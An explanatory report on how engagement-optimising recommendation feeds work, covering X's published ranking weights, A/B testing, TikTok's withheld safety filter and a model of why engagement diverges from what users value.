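# Engagement-optimising recommendation algorithms and how they use people's preferences for convenience and safety

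## What these systems are and which preferences they serve

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items for a person, usually based on records of past behaviour. Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and YouTube use recommender systems to fill their feeds, and Netflix and Amazon use them to suggest films and products. On social media, most of these systems are designed to increase engagement, meaning recorded behaviour on a platform such as clicks, likes, replies, watch time and return visits. The software estimates how likely a person is to respond to a post in these ways, combines the estimates into a single ranking score and puts the highest-scoring posts first.

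Personalisation is engineers' term for selecting items for one person using data about that person. The Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech research centre at Columbia University, summarises the method as predicting how someone will respond to a post from how similar people responded to similar posts. People count as similar mainly if they have engaged with the same things. Age and location help with predictions for new users but soon stop mattering, because data about behaviour accumulates quickly. The institute estimates that someone who spends an hour a day on TikTok for four years leaves a record on more than half a million videos. Each response also becomes training data for later predictions, creating a feedback loop in which the system's choices shape behaviour and that behaviour trains the system.

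The predictions are less accurate than their reputation suggests. On most platforms, people engage with fewer than 1% of the posts recommended to them, and on TikTok with a little over 5%. The systems do much better across millions of people, where a slight advantage in prediction adds up, than with one person on a single evening.

### From friends' posts to posts from anyone

Amazon ran the first widely known recommender online in the late 1990s. It suggested products that other buyers of the same item had also bought. Social media companies adopted recommenders only in the 2010s. Before that, they usually used a chronological feed, which lists posts from followed accounts, newest first, without ranking them by a predicted score. Twitter's feed stayed mostly chronological until 2016.

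Facebook moved earlier and in stages, starting with the launch of its News Feed on 5 September 2006. Mark Zuckerberg recalled, at an event covered by Fortune (2016), that until then people who put something on their profile had no guarantee that anyone would see it, because friends had to go and look. Facebook (2006) described the new page as a constantly updating list of stories about a person's friends. So the feed began as a way to save people effort, and somebody at the company was already deciding what went into it. Chris Cox, who helped make the feed, later described the early ranking as "turning knobs", with photos moved up a little and other stories down, partly in response to angry emails.

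By 2010 Facebook had turned these settings into a formula called EdgeRank, which combined how close the user was to the poster, the type of item and its age. Engineers still set the values by hand, and the result was still roughly newest-first. Machine learning replaced EdgeRank soon afterwards. In 2013 MarTech's *EdgeRank Is Dead* reported that the new model had as many as 100,000 weights, according to Lars Backstrom, who managed the ranking team. A typical user had about 1,500 stories waiting at each visit, and the software estimated how likely the user was to like each one and how likely they were to hide it.

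These systems still ranked posts that came mostly from friends and followed pages. TikTok, which the Chinese company ByteDance launched in 2016 and brought to the United States in 2018, largely dropped that limit. Its main feed, the For You page, draws on videos from anyone. TikTok (2023) says that its signals include likes, shares, comments and follows, that it gives heavy weight to whether someone watches a longer video to the end, and that an account's follower count is not a direct factor. A new user with no friends on the app gets a full feed immediately, based at first on a few interests they choose or on popular videos.

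Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, answered with Reels, its own short recommended videos, on Instagram in 2020 and on Facebook in 2021. Much of what outsiders know about the result comes from *Federal Trade Commission v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2025), a ruling by the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia in an antitrust case that Meta won. Americans now spend 17% of their time on Facebook and 7% of their time on Instagram looking at content from friends, and most of the rest watching strangers' videos.

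The judge attributed this to ranking and to three other changes. Phones and mobile data became good enough to watch video anywhere. People's friend lists became outdated, full of acquaintances from a decade ago. People also posted less in public because they preferred group chats, so Instagram's staff wrote of "running out" of friends' posts to show.

### Advertising as a price paid in attention

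Facebook and Instagram have always been free to use, and advertising accounts for over 97% of Meta's revenue. *Social Media Advertising Loads as Prices* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues, 2026) treats the ad load, the share of a feed that consists of adverts, as a price that users pay in attention instead of money. A platform's revenue from one person is then roughly the time that person spends on it, multiplied by the ad load and by what advertisers pay.

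Researchers measured an average advert load of about 13% on Facebook, or one advert for every eight items. Someone who scrolls past 80 items sees ten adverts. If a better-chosen feed keeps the same person scrolling to 160, the platform shows twenty, and the person doesn't sense any increase in adverts per item.

Recommendation algorithms optimise for clicks and watch time as stand-ins for larger goals, such as revenue or users' contentment, because engagement is easier to measure, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute. No company can trace how showing a person one post at one moment affects their loyalty a year later, but it can immediately record whether they stopped, watched or tapped.

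Users seem to mind adverts very little. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues recruited 1,810 American Facebook users to install a browser extension, watched their activity for six weeks, and then hid most adverts from some of them for another six. The extension cut the adverts people saw by 82%, but their active time rose by only 6%. A combined index of engagement rose by 0.03 standard deviations. (A standard deviation measures how widely people differ; an effect of 0.1 is small and 0.5 is moderate.) The extension worked only on desktop browsers, not phones, but Facebook's own long-running test found a similar effect, with users who see no adverts spending 7% more time there. In Europe, where Meta must offer ad-free versions for €5.99 to €7.99 a month, fewer than 0.01% of users have bought one.

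In another arm of the experiment, the researchers kept the number of adverts the same but replaced each one with an advert meant for somebody else. Participants in this arm spent 13% less time on Facebook over the longer run. So well-matched adverts help keep people there, or at least badly matched ones help drive them away.

The researchers conclude that the advertising model does not appear to exploit consumers, since people tolerate adverts far better than fees. That seems right, but they hold the quality of the content constant, so the finding covers what users accept in exchange for time on Facebook and doesn't explain how the feed gets them to spend that time. The way Meta allocates adverts also complicates the conclusion. It adjusts the number for each person and shows more to the users it expects to cut back least, so the people most attached to the app see the most adverts.

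### Ease

Convenience means getting something with less effort, less time or fewer decisions. In his 2018 essay *The Tyranny of Convenience*, the law professor Tim Wu defined it as "more efficient and easier ways of doing personal tasks" and argued that people underrate its power. Wu prefers to brew his coffee, for example, but rarely does because instant is so easy. Convenience also reinforces itself. As Amazon becomes easier to use, more people use it, and the company grows and can afford to make it easier still.

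In *The Tyranny of Convenience*, an Art of Manliness podcast interview from the same year, Wu traced the modern taste for ease to washing machines, vacuum cleaners and instant oats, which relieved women in particular of days of drudgery. He does not think this taste began as a trick. He saw a second wave starting with the Sony Walkman, which made it easier for people to choose and enjoy things to their own taste. A recommended feed fits that second wave closely, because it offers people something that suits them and saves them the work of finding it.

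People do not always choose convenience. Wu recalled that the psychologist B. F. Skinner invented an enclosed box to make minding a baby less work, and that it sold about 300 units. People will refuse to save effort if they can see what they would give up. A feed makes the loss harder to see because it takes only a few seconds at a time.

By the winter of 2025–26, Wu had turned from the preference for convenience to the businesses built on it. In Columbia Magazine's *How Corporations Trap Us Inside ‘Convenience Cocoons’*, he described companies that try to supply nearly everything a customer wants in one place, so that the customer never has a reason to leave. Customers can still leave, but friction keeps them there. Friction is any small effort or pause between a person and the next item, in this case typing in a card number or opening an account elsewhere. The company removes friction inside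 its cocoon and benefits from the friction of leaving it.

In *An Excerpt from The Age of Extraction*, the introduction to his 2025 book, Wu grants that the platforms are useful but objects to how finely their owners have tuned them to take data, attention and money in return. Reviewing the book in *Tim Wu, The Age of Extraction*, Dohee Kim (2026) points out that Wu writes comparatively little about users' own agency.

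### Safety

The preference for safety is a looser idea than the preference for convenience. It covers three related tendencies: alertness to threat, a liking for the familiar and predictable, and a liking for social contact with little risk of rejection. These tendencies can draw people to different kinds of content. A video about a nearby burglary holds attention by alarming the viewer, while another video from a favourite cook holds it by soothing them.

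The political scientist José Marichal (2025), in *You Must Become an Algorithmic Problem*, gives an account of the first two. He borrows the idea of the social contract, which Hobbes and Locke used to explain why people submit to a state, and asks what people get for submitting to a feed. He argues that the internet's unlimited supply of things to read and watch makes people anxious. They hand over what he calls their "curational autonomy", the job of choosing for themselves, and get relief from that anxiety. They also get a narrower world that seems more certain, because the feed leaves out jarring material or presents it in a form they can mock. In exchange, the company takes their data and sorts them into groups for advertisers.

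Marichal calls the safety these systems offer an illusion. His clearest example comes from doorbell cameras rather than recommendation feeds. The cameras scan the street for anything unusual, and their owners come to depend on the scanning.

He calls this a thought experiment and does not test it. The figures he cites, such as the 54% of Americans who at least sometimes get news from social media, show that people use feeds but not why. Boredom or habit would produce the same numbers. His argument is still useful because it connects the preferences for convenience and safety. Someone who lets a feed choose saves effort and avoids the discomfort of choosing badly, and an observer cannot tell the two motives apart.

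He says little about social risk. The antitrust ruling found that people have largely stopped posting to hundreds of acquaintances and instead send things to a friend or a small group. The judge attributed this to convenience and changing norms. Fear of a poor reception could also explain the change, though the ruling doesn't establish this.

### When serving a preference becomes exploiting it

In this report, a company exploits people's preference for convenience or safety when its system gains from behaviour that they would not endorse on reflection. Profit alone is not enough, since a bakery profits from hunger without exploiting its customers. Someone who watches an hour of bicycle repair videos and is glad they did has not been exploited, even though the platform made money. Someone who opens the same app to answer a message, stays for forty minutes and would take the time back if they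 could has been exploited, provided that this is their settled view and not a passing twinge of guilt.

The test does not depend on what anyone at the company intended. Social media companies have hired hundreds of psychologists, but the Knight First Amendment Institute reports that their expertise is used mostly in designing the apps, and that the ranking uses very little human insight about what makes a good recommendation. The software looks for patterns in behaviour, so it can exploit a weakness that nobody has identified. This is how adverts showing earwax and toenail fungus spread across the web. If one person in a thousand clicks out of morbid curiosity, the system records a success, and it records nothing about the people who were disgusted.

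The test also leaves out harm to other people, which needs to be assessed separately. A person might fully endorse an evening spent on angry political posts even if it harms others by increasing affective polarisation, the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own political side and towards the other.

Many people would say that the second part of the test is rarely met. Wu himself writes that making things easier "isn't wicked" and that it most helps people with the most drudgery in their lives. Sorting through 1,500 stories by hand would be tedious, and the feed does it for free. They could also point to what people do when companies give them the choice. Platforms learn this from A/B tests, which give randomly chosen users a changed version and compare them with the rest. When Instagram introduced Reels, it withheld the feature from a control group. Users with Reels spent 48%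 more time on the app, opened it over 10% more often and were about 5% less likely to give it up.

The government's lawyers objected that users kept saying in surveys that they wanted to see more from their friends. The judge gave less weight to stated preference (what people say they want when asked) than to revealed preference (what their behaviour suggests they want). He concluded from users' behaviour that Meta was giving them what they wanted.

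This is a strong argument, and anyone who thinks heavy use is a kind of capture has to answer it. But the judge had to decide whether Meta held a monopoly, which he could do without asking whether people were glad of the extra time. The Reels experiment shows that the videos hold people's attention for longer, which both sides already believed. It doesn't show whether people are glad of this, just as a record of Wu's purchases would show that he often chooses instant coffee but not whether he is glad to.

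Another experiment in the same ruling less clearly shows that people's behaviour is a better guide to their preferences than what they say. Facebook raised the amount of friends' content in some users' feeds by 20% and lowered it in others', and time spent barely changed in either group. The judge took this as a sign that users do not much care for friends' posts. It equally means that, within that range and while friends kept posting, Facebook could have given people what they asked for with almost no loss of engagement.

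## How a feed is ranked and tuned to engagement

X, formerly Twitter, is the only major social network that publishes code from its recommender system, so its For You feed is the easiest to examine. Elon Musk, who controls the company, promised on 10 January 2026 to release the code within a week and update it every four weeks, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026). The first release came on 20 January and the next major one on 15 May. On 13 August X added the weights it gives to different kinds of response, according to Antipov's *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* ("Copying a link is worth 40 times a like", 2026).

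### One request, step by step

xAI, Musk's AI company, describes the process in *X For You Feed Algorithm* (2026), the guide that accompanies the code. When someone opens the feed, a program called Home Mixer fetches a record of what that person has recently liked, answered and shared. It also fetches the accounts and topics they follow and a list of posts they have already seen.

The software then gathers candidates, meaning posts that might go into the feed, from two main places. Thunder keeps recent posts in memory so that the software can find those from followed accounts in less than a millisecond. Phoenix Retrieval looks for posts from accounts the person does not follow. It turns the person's history into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and each post into another list of the same length. It compares the two lists by multiplying them entry by entry and adding up the results.

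Suppose the lists had only two entries and a keen cyclist's history gave (0.9, 0.1). A post about bicycle brakes at (0.8, 0.2) would score 0.72 + 0.02 = 0.74, and a post about a tax bill at (0.1, 0.9) would score 0.09 + 0.09 = 0.18. The software would pick the post about brakes. Real embeddings are much longer, with 256 entries even in the small demonstration model that X released in May, and nobody labels the entries "cycling" or "tax". Training adjusts the entries until each person's list is close to the lists for posts they have engaged with.

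Home Mixer next looks up each candidate's text, author and video length, then drops duplicates, old posts, the user's own posts and anything they have already seen. It also follows the user's explicit instructions, whatever the software predicts, by dropping posts from accounts they have blocked or muted and posts containing words they have muted.

A second part of Phoenix then estimates what the person would do with each remaining post. It is a transformer, the type of neural network behind chatbots, and xAI adapted it from Grok-1, an early version of its chatbot model. Instead of estimating the next word from a sequence of words, as a chatbot's transformer does, it estimates the probability of each possible response to a candidate post from the sequence of the person's past actions.

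The guide names fifteen responses. The company broadly welcomes eleven of them: liking, replying, reposting, quoting, clicking, opening the author's profile, watching a video, enlarging a photo, sharing, lingering on the post and following its author. The other four are tapping "not interested", muting, blocking and reporting. The guide's list is incomplete, since the developer nisalrenuja (2026) counted 22 predicted signals in the May code.

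The software multiplies each probability by a weight, adds the results to get the ranking score, and adjusts that score for repeated authors and for posts by strangers. It sorts the candidates and keeps the top ones. After that, one filter removes deleted posts, spam and gore, and another removes duplicate branches of the same conversation. A separate module places the adverts and keeps them away from sensitive posts.

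xAI says it has "eliminated every single hand-engineered feature" from this system. Engineers no longer decide that photos matter more than text, as Facebook's did when they set the values in EdgeRank. But people at X still choose the filters, the weights and the adjustments, and those choices can reverse the order of two posts even when the predictions stay the same.

X's transformer scores each candidate post separately, so that a post's score doesn't depend on the rest of the batch and the software can store it for reuse. But the model then has no estimate of what the whole feed will be like. If ten posts about local burglaries each score well for someone, the model scores the tenth as though the other nine were absent. X has to reduce repetition afterwards, mainly by penalising repeated authors, which would do nothing about ten burglary posts from ten accounts.

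### The scoring formula

The central calculation is short:

score = sum of (weight × predicted probability), over all the predicted actions

Take two posts and three actions. The weights here are invented: 1 for a like, 10 for a reply and −50 for a report.

| | Chance of a like | Chance of a reply | Chance of a report | Score | Score if a reply counts 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post A | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.15 | 0.06 |
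| Post B | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.004 | 0.34 | −0.11 |

Post A scores 0.10 + 0.10 − 0.05 = 0.15. Post B scores 0.04 + 0.50 − 0.20 = 0.34 and ranks first, although the person is less than half as likely to like it and four times as likely to report it. Post A might be a friend's holiday photo and post B a rude opinion about a football manager. If an engineer cuts the reply weight from 10 to 1, the photo scores 0.06 and the opinion −0.11, so the photo ranks first. The predictions are the same in both cases, so even perfect predictions would not determine the order of the feed until somebody chose the weights.

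The penalty for repeated authors comes after this sum. The notes on X's code in skills.sh's *x algo scoring* quote the formula, in which the software multiplies a post's score by

(1 − floor) × decay^n + floor

where n is the number of posts by the same author already ahead of it. In the August release the decay is 0.5 and the floor is 0.25. An author's first post therefore keeps its full score, the second keeps 62.5%, the third about 44%, and no post drops below 25%. If the author of post B had written three such posts, their scores would be 0.34, 0.21 and 0.149, and the third would fall just behind the holiday photo.

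X also multiplies the scores of posts from accounts the user doesn't follow by 0.75, so such a post needs an initial score a third higher than a followed account's to rank equally. According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blog walkthrough of the code, authors with fewer than 1,000 followers can get a boost for posts that few people have seen. The walkthrough also describes how the software converts negative totals to a narrow range just above zero, keeping those posts in order and below all the others. Without that step, multiplying a negative score by 0.75 would move the post up.

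### The weights X published

These are the main weights in the August release. X can change them at any time.

| Predicted action | Weight |
|---|---|
| Copying the post's link | 20 |
| Replying | 5 |
| Quoting the post | 5 |
| Sending it in a private message | 5 |
| Following the author | 4 |
| Reposting | 1 |
| Liking | 0.5 |
| Clicking | 0.4 |
| Opening the author's profile | 0 |
| Blocking the author | −31.2 |
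| Tapping "not interested" | −43.2 |
| Muting the author | −58.8 |
| Reporting | −234 |

A reply between people who follow each other gets an extra 15, which gives it the same weight as a copied link. Muting counts for nearly twice as much as blocking. X also predicts profile visits but does not count them.

Each weight in the table multiplies the predicted chance that a particular viewer will take that action, so an actual copied link does not earn a post 40 times as much as a like. Rare actions need large weights to have any influence. If a viewer has a 2% chance of liking a post and a 0.05% chance of copying its link, each adds 0.01 to the score. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us* made a similar point about an earlier release, that a higher score does not translate directly into a larger audience because the post still has to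 beat whatever else is available to each person.

With X's weights, post A from the example scores −0.13 and post B −0.67. The holiday photo ranks above the rude post, but both land near the bottom of the feed, mostly because the example assumes a lot of reports. If reports were ten times rarer for both posts, B would rank higher, with 0.18 to A's 0.08. The heavy penalty for reports therefore protects people from the rude post only if the model predicts that they will report it. Most people who dislike a post scroll past it, which the software records, if at all, as a lack of interest.

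X has never published the information outsiders would need to check those expectations. The January release lacked both the weights and the training data, as Leibniz-HBI, a German media research institute, noted in *Code of X's Algorithm Published*. Researchers told Engadget that the release was not open in a way they could use (*X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say*, 2026). The May release included a small trained model that anyone can run, but helloai found no numerical weights in it (*X just open sourced its algorithm*).

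In August, X filled the largest gap and also published the code that filters problematic posts. *What's missing*, an anonymous guide to the repository, lists what X still withholds: the trained model that runs the real feed, the code that assembles a person's action history, the advert auction, and the instructions given to Grox, the system that classifies posts by content. X also blanked out several of the severity cutoffs that trigger the filters.

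Outsiders can calculate a post's score from the model's probabilities, but they cannot get those probabilities. This matters to people who suspect Musk of promoting his own posts and those of his allies. Favouritism was easier to spot in 2023, when Twitter first published ranking code. In *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm*, New York University's Center for Social Media and Politics pointed to a line of code that could double a paying subscriber's score among people who did not follow them and quadruple it among those who did. A trained model could favour the same accounts without an explicit rule in the code.

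### What a high position adds

The order in which a feed shows posts itself influences what people do. In *The Ranking Effect* (2025), Chan, Choi and colleagues measured this with 585 American adults who had used Reddit, a site of discussion forums. Participants saw three sets of ten posts in screenshots of r/popular, the page of trending posts that Reddit shows to logged-out visitors. They had two minutes per set to pick one to three posts they wanted to read.

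The researchers rotated each set of ten posts, so that a given post was at the top for some participants and further down for others, with nearly the same neighbours each time. Moving a post from the top to anywhere between sixth and tenth place made the odds that someone would pick it about 40% lower. In terms of probability, a post with a 20% chance of being picked at the top would have about a 13% chance lower down.

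Participants rarely mentioned position when the researchers asked how they had chosen posts. They also did not rate the same post as more relevant, trustworthy or better made when it was near the top. Showing or hiding the number of upvotes and comments made no significant difference. People seem to have started at the top and picked good enough posts as they came to them. That would be a sensible way to save effort, but the experiment did not test this explanation.

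Choosing from a screenshot is easier than using a real feed. The participants had to pick something and could see there were only ten posts. On an app that plays one video at a time, many people leave before the tenth, so the effect of position could well be larger there. The experiment shows that order alone affects attention, by enough to matter to anyone whose post is in seventh place.

People's tendency to click on whatever is at the top also creates a problem for the companies, because they train their models on clicks. A post that got clicks because of its position looks, in the data, like a post that people wanted. Engineers at YouTube have tried to separate the two. *Recommending What Video to Watch Next* (Zhao et al., 2019) describes a small side model that takes a video's position into account during training. When the system ranks new videos, the engineers leave the position blank,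 so that the score depends more on the video itself and less on where earlier videos appeared.

### What other companies count

Facebook used a similar points system. In January 2018 it changed its News Feed to favour what it called "meaningful social interactions". The Wall Street Journal obtained internal documents in 2021 that listed the point values. A like was worth one point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without added text was worth five, and a significant comment or reshare was worth 30. Facebook then adjusted the points according to whether the people involved were friends, members of the same group or strangers.

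X's August weights count a reply as ten likes, and Facebook's counted a substantial comment as 30. Both companies had reason to favour comments, since a comment takes more effort than a like and gives the post's author a reason to come back, but neither formula distinguishes a warm comment from a furious one.

In 2021 the New York Times published a simplified version of TikTok's formula that appeared in an internal document. The formula adds together the predicted chance of a like, the predicted chance of a comment, the expected playing time and the chance that the person plays the video, each multiplied by its own weight. Boeker and Urman (2022) audited TikTok from outside and found that watch time and follows influenced the feed more than the other signals they tested. Watch time is especially useful to TikTok because the app can record it for every video it plays without the viewer doing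 anything, whereas X's model relies on the viewer tapping or pausing.

YouTube has been more open than the other platforms about changing what it measures. Until 2012 it favoured videos that got clicks, then switched to watch time. *Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* (Covington, Adams and Sargin, 2016) explains that ranking by clicks promoted videos with misleading titles that people soon stopped watching. The system it describes ranked videos by expected watch time, which is roughly the chance of a click multiplied by how long the person would stay. In a hypothetical example, a misleading video that 10% of people click and watch for 20 seconds has an expected watch time of two seconds per showing, compared with twelve seconds for a lecture that 2% click and watch for ten minutes.

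Ranking by watch time fixed one way of gaming the system but favoured another, because a long video can collect more minutes than a short one without being better. YouTube then began asking people about videos they had watched. Cristos Goodrow, one of its engineering executives, wrote in 2021 that viewers rate a video from one to five stars, and that only time spent on videos rated four or five counts as "valued watchtime". Few people fill in surveys, so YouTube trained a model to predict how other viewers would have answered.

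Meta has moved in the same direction. Its engineers wrote in January 2026 that Facebook Reels asks some viewers how well a video matches their interests and uses a model trained on the answers to help rank videos for everybody. The predicted answer is one more term in the ranking score, and somebody has to decide how much weight to give it relative to predicted watch time.

The newest systems seem at first not to use the sum. Engineers call them generative recommenders, because they produce the next item directly, much as a chatbot produces the next word. *PLUM* (He et al., 2025) describes one for YouTube that represents each video as a short series of tokens and adapts a language model to generate them. *OneRec* (Deng et al., 2025) describes a single model, built by the Chinese video company Kuaishou, that finds and orders videos in one step. It generates a whole batch together, so it can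 take account of how the videos fit with one another, which X's system cannot do because it scores items separately.

Kuaishou still judged the new design by watch time, which it reported rose 1.6%. A second model, trained on records of what viewers watched and liked, rated the generated batches, and Kuaishou trained the recommender towards the highest-rated ones. The system still reflects how the company weighs likes against minutes watched, but those preferences are now inside a trained model, where they are harder to read than in a table of weights.

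### How companies choose the weights

Engineers usually set a weight, such as counting a reply as ten likes, by trying several values in A/B tests, because no theory gives the right number. A test of a new weight typically runs for a week or two, and engineers keep the change if the metrics they want to raise go up. The Knight First Amendment Institute observed that platforms adjust these weights often, and Twitter had already changed its published file once by the time the institute wrote about it. nisalrenuja found that X's May code lets engineers change the weights while the system is running.

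Companies use the formula to rank individual posts, but they decide whether to change it using launch metrics, which are different from the actions in the formula. These tend to be daily active users (the number of people who open the app on a given day), retention (the share who are still using it weeks later) and total time spent in the app. If a higher weight on replies brings more people back the next day, the company raises the weight, whether or not anyone there thinks replies are good for people.

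An internal TikTok document described adding daily active users as the "ultimate goal", according to a briefing by a campaign group, the Tech Oversight Project's *TikTok's Growing Disinformation Problem Compounded By Looming Influence Of China* (2023). Other internal documents came out when American states sued the company. OPB's *States probed TikTok for years* (2024) quotes a project manager who wrote, "Our goal is not to reduce the time spent," and a colleague who said the aim was to contribute to daily active users and retention. In the same documents, an executive called the videos that tell people to take a break from scrolling a good talking point with policymakers but "not altogether effective".

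Useful changes often have tiny effects, which gives companies that want to detect them a reason to make their test groups very large. Suppose 60% of users open an app each day and a new weight raises that to 60.1%. For an app with 100 million users, the change brings 100,000 extra visitors a day. Chance alone would often produce a gap that big between two groups of a million people, but almost never between two groups of ten million.

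Short tests can also give the wrong answer. People click on a new feature because it is new, and they may take months to tire of something annoying. To catch this, companies keep a holdout, a group that goes without a change for a long time after everyone else has it. The Instagram users without Reels and the Facebook users who see no adverts are both examples. Facebook's analysts described another in 2022, in which Facebook sent some people far fewer notifications. Those people used the app less at first, so Facebook would have concluded from a two-week test that it should keep sending the notifications. Over about a year, however, their use recovered and then rose above that of people who got the usual number.

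Even a long holdout largely fails to measure how a new ranking would change what people post, because the people in it share a network with everyone else. If X gave 1% of its users a feed that favoured long, careful posts, those users would still be choosing from posts written for the ordinary feed. Writers would change what they produce only if the new ranking reached most of their readers. An A/B test therefore mainly measures how each person responds to a different selection of existing posts.

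### TikTok's test of a safety filter

A holdout deliberately withholds something from people, and withholding a protection is harder to defend. On 4 August 2026 Bloomberg published "TikTok Withheld a Safety Feature from Millions. One Died by Suicide," Olivia Carville's report on a confidential TikTok document from March 2023. The document surfaced in litigation against social media companies and is under a court seal.

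In 2021 TikTok developed a change to its algorithm to break up runs of similar videos on subjects such as sadness, loneliness and extreme dieting. One sad video may do no harm, but a formula that scores each video separately will keep showing more of them to someone who watches them to the end. TikTok announced in December 2021 that it was testing ways to prevent this. According to a letter from two senators, published by Senator Blackburn's office (2026), it did not say that it would leave 10% of its American users, about 15 million people including children, without the change.

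The test ran for up to a year. TikTok wanted to know whether the safer feed reduced "stickiness", meaning how reliably people come back, as The Next Web explained in *TikTok kept a safety fix from 15 million US users “by design”*. The document, quoted by Carville (2026) in *Senators demand answers from TikTok About ‘depraved’ experiment*, described the choice as "a delicate balance across safety and the ability to measure" the effect on daily active users.

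TikTok's system randomly assigned Chase Nasca, a 16-year-old from New York State, to the group without the filter on 25 January 2022. He died by suicide in February. TikTok later reviewed the 7,563 videos he had seen in his last two weeks, an average of 540 a day. It found that 73% had themes such as sadness or personal struggles but broke no rules, and that almost 10% broke its rules. According to the document, the company's measures against filter bubbles "did not take effect on this user by design".

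Those facts show that TikTok had built a filter against this pattern of viewing, had judged it good enough for 90% of its American users, and kept it from him in order to measure something else. Most of the videos were within the rules, so ordinary moderation would have left them in place, and only a change to the ranking could have made them less frequent in his feed. Nobody can know whether the filter would have saved him, and the published figures do not include how many of those videos it would have replaced.

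TikTok told reporters that the test was routine and that it has refined its testing since. A spokesperson expressed sympathy for families who had suffered a loss and said TikTok was "deeply committed" to its users' safety. The claim that the method was ordinary has some merit. Without a comparison group, a company cannot tell whether a safety feature works, and an untested filter might do nothing or lead people to something worse. A former leader of TikTok's trust and safety team, who had not known about the test at the time, agreed that A/B tests are common. He told Bloomberg that this one was flawed because the group was too big and the test should have excluded minors and suicide videos.

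The size and length of the test are the strongest evidence against TikTok's defence. A company can find out whether a filter reduces the number of sad videos in people's feeds with a modest group and a few days, since the feed changes immediately and the difference should be large. A test on fifteen million people for up to a year makes sense for detecting a slight change in how often people return. TikTok's own reviewers seem to have reached a similar view, as they recommended a control group of less than 1% and a seven-day test. They noted that a 1% group would still leave at least 1.8 million Americans without the update.

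The senators, Marsha Blackburn and Richard Blumenthal, called the experiment "depraved" and gave TikTok until 1 September to answer 13 questions. They asked for the full results, including whether the filter had reduced people's exposure to harmful videos. They also asked whether TikTok had ever dropped or altered a safety feature because it reduced engagement.

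## Why engagement differs from what people want

Companies that rank by engagement assume that people's choices reveal their preferences. Economists have made the same assumption for about a century, and it is often right. For example, someone who watches bicycle repair videos every evening probably likes them.

*Human bias in algorithm design* (Morewedge, Mullainathan and colleagues, 2023) describes where the assumption that choices reveal preferences fails. One problem is that choices depend on how options are presented. Workers save more for retirement if the money comes out of future pay rises than out of their present pay. An algorithm trained on choices made under the first arrangement would infer that people like saving, and one trained on the second would infer that they don't, even if the workers' wishes were identical.

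People also want different things at different times. Netflix users tend to fill their watch lists with highbrow films and then stream the lowbrow ones that Netflix recommends. A recommender trained on what they stream will favour what they want in the moment over what they planned to watch. That can be the right choice, since someone who is tired after work may have good reason to prefer a sitcom to a documentary.

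### A user with two minds

In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) model this conflict mathematically. They assume a company that wants to make its users happy but can only see how long they stay. Any harm in the model therefore comes from misreading behaviour, not from the company's need for advertising money.

The model divides the user into an impulsive System 1 and a reflective System 2. If an item appeals to System 1, the user moves on to the next item without considering whether to stop. Otherwise, System 2 decides whether to stay. System 2 also decides whether to open the app, based on what a visit is usually worth.

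In the simplest case, someone opens the app for one thing, such as a friend's message, and System 2 leaves at its first chance. Call the probability that an item holds System 1 *p*. The person certainly sees the first item, sees a second with probability *p*, a third with probability *p*², and so on. The expected session is

1 + *p* + *p*² + … = 1/(1 − *p*) items.

If *p* is 0.5, the person sees two items on average. If the company finds items that are more gripping and *p* rises to 0.9, the person sees ten, although the items are no more valuable.

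Suppose the message is worth 12 units to the person, and each item takes up time that would be worth 1 unit elsewhere. The visit is then worth 12 − 2 = 10 units in the first case and 12 − 10 = 2 in the second, so the session that is five times as long is worth a fifth as much.

Most people want more than one item, so the full model adds a probability *q* that System 2 is still interested after each item. While the interest lasts, items are worth *v* each on average. Afterwards they are worth nothing to System 2, but they still use up time worth *W* each. This gives two formulas:

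session length = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

value of the visit = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

In both formulas, the first term covers the items the person wanted and the second covers the items they saw after they'd had enough. If *q* is zero, the session length again reduces to 1/(1 − *p*). Kleinberg and colleagues call *p* the "moreishness" of the content, from "moreish", a British word describing food that is hard to stop eating.

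### Why an A/B test cannot tell the difference

The table applies these formulas to an invented feed, with *v* = 3 and *W* = 1, and to two ways of changing it.

| | *p* | *q* | Items wanted | Items beyond that | Session length | Value of the visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original feed | 0.5 | 0.8 | 5 | 1 | 6 | 9 |
| More moreish feed | 0.8 | 0.8 | 5 | 4 | 9 | 6 |
| More interesting feed | 0.5 | 0.875 | 8 | 1 | 9 | 15 |

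Both changes lengthen the average session from six items to nine. A company that tested either one against the original would see engagement rise by 50% and launch it, even though one change makes the visit worth a third less and the other makes it worth two-thirds more. A larger test would measure session length more precisely but would still not measure the value of the visit.

Studying the full distribution of session lengths wouldn't solve the problem either, because swapping *p* and *q* leaves it unchanged. If *p* were 0.8 and *q* 0.5, the reverse of the original feed, the company would see the same mix of short and long sessions, but the visits would be worth nothing instead of 9.

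If the company keeps raising *p* in this example, sessions lengthen to about 15 items, at which point the visit is worth nothing to the user. Beyond that, System 2 stops opening the app. The company sees engagement climb steadily until one of its heaviest users deletes their account. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that whenever only moreishness varies, the feed with the longest sessions leaves the user with no net benefit.

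Companies that also track daily active users and retention can detect the loss of people who were close to quitting, but not a drop in value for those who stay. Kleinberg and colleagues say this tracking helps, since longer sessions among fewer people suggest that something is wrong. But a person whose visits fall in value from 9 to 6 keeps coming back, because 6 is still better than staying away.

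Maximising engagement isn't always harmful in the model. Kleinberg and colleagues compare some content to crisps and some to salad, and a host who keeps refilling the salad bowl does no harm. They prove that engagement is a good guide if no content is very moreish and all of it is about equally valuable. Content can also become more valuable as it becomes more moreish. If *v* in the example rises from 3 towards 4 as *p* rises from 0 towards 1, the visit is worth most when sessions last about six items. A company that maximised session length would continue to nearly 20 items, where the value is again zero.

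The model is not based on data, and it assumes that System 2's preferences are the person's real ones. It also assigns zero value to everything watched after System 2 loses interest. Most people get some pleasure from videos they didn't mean to watch, so the loss is probably smaller than the formulas imply. We need the experiments on self-control and habit to estimate how often people overstay. The model does show that longer sessions alone cannot establish whether people are overstaying.

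### Clicks that count the same and are worth different amounts

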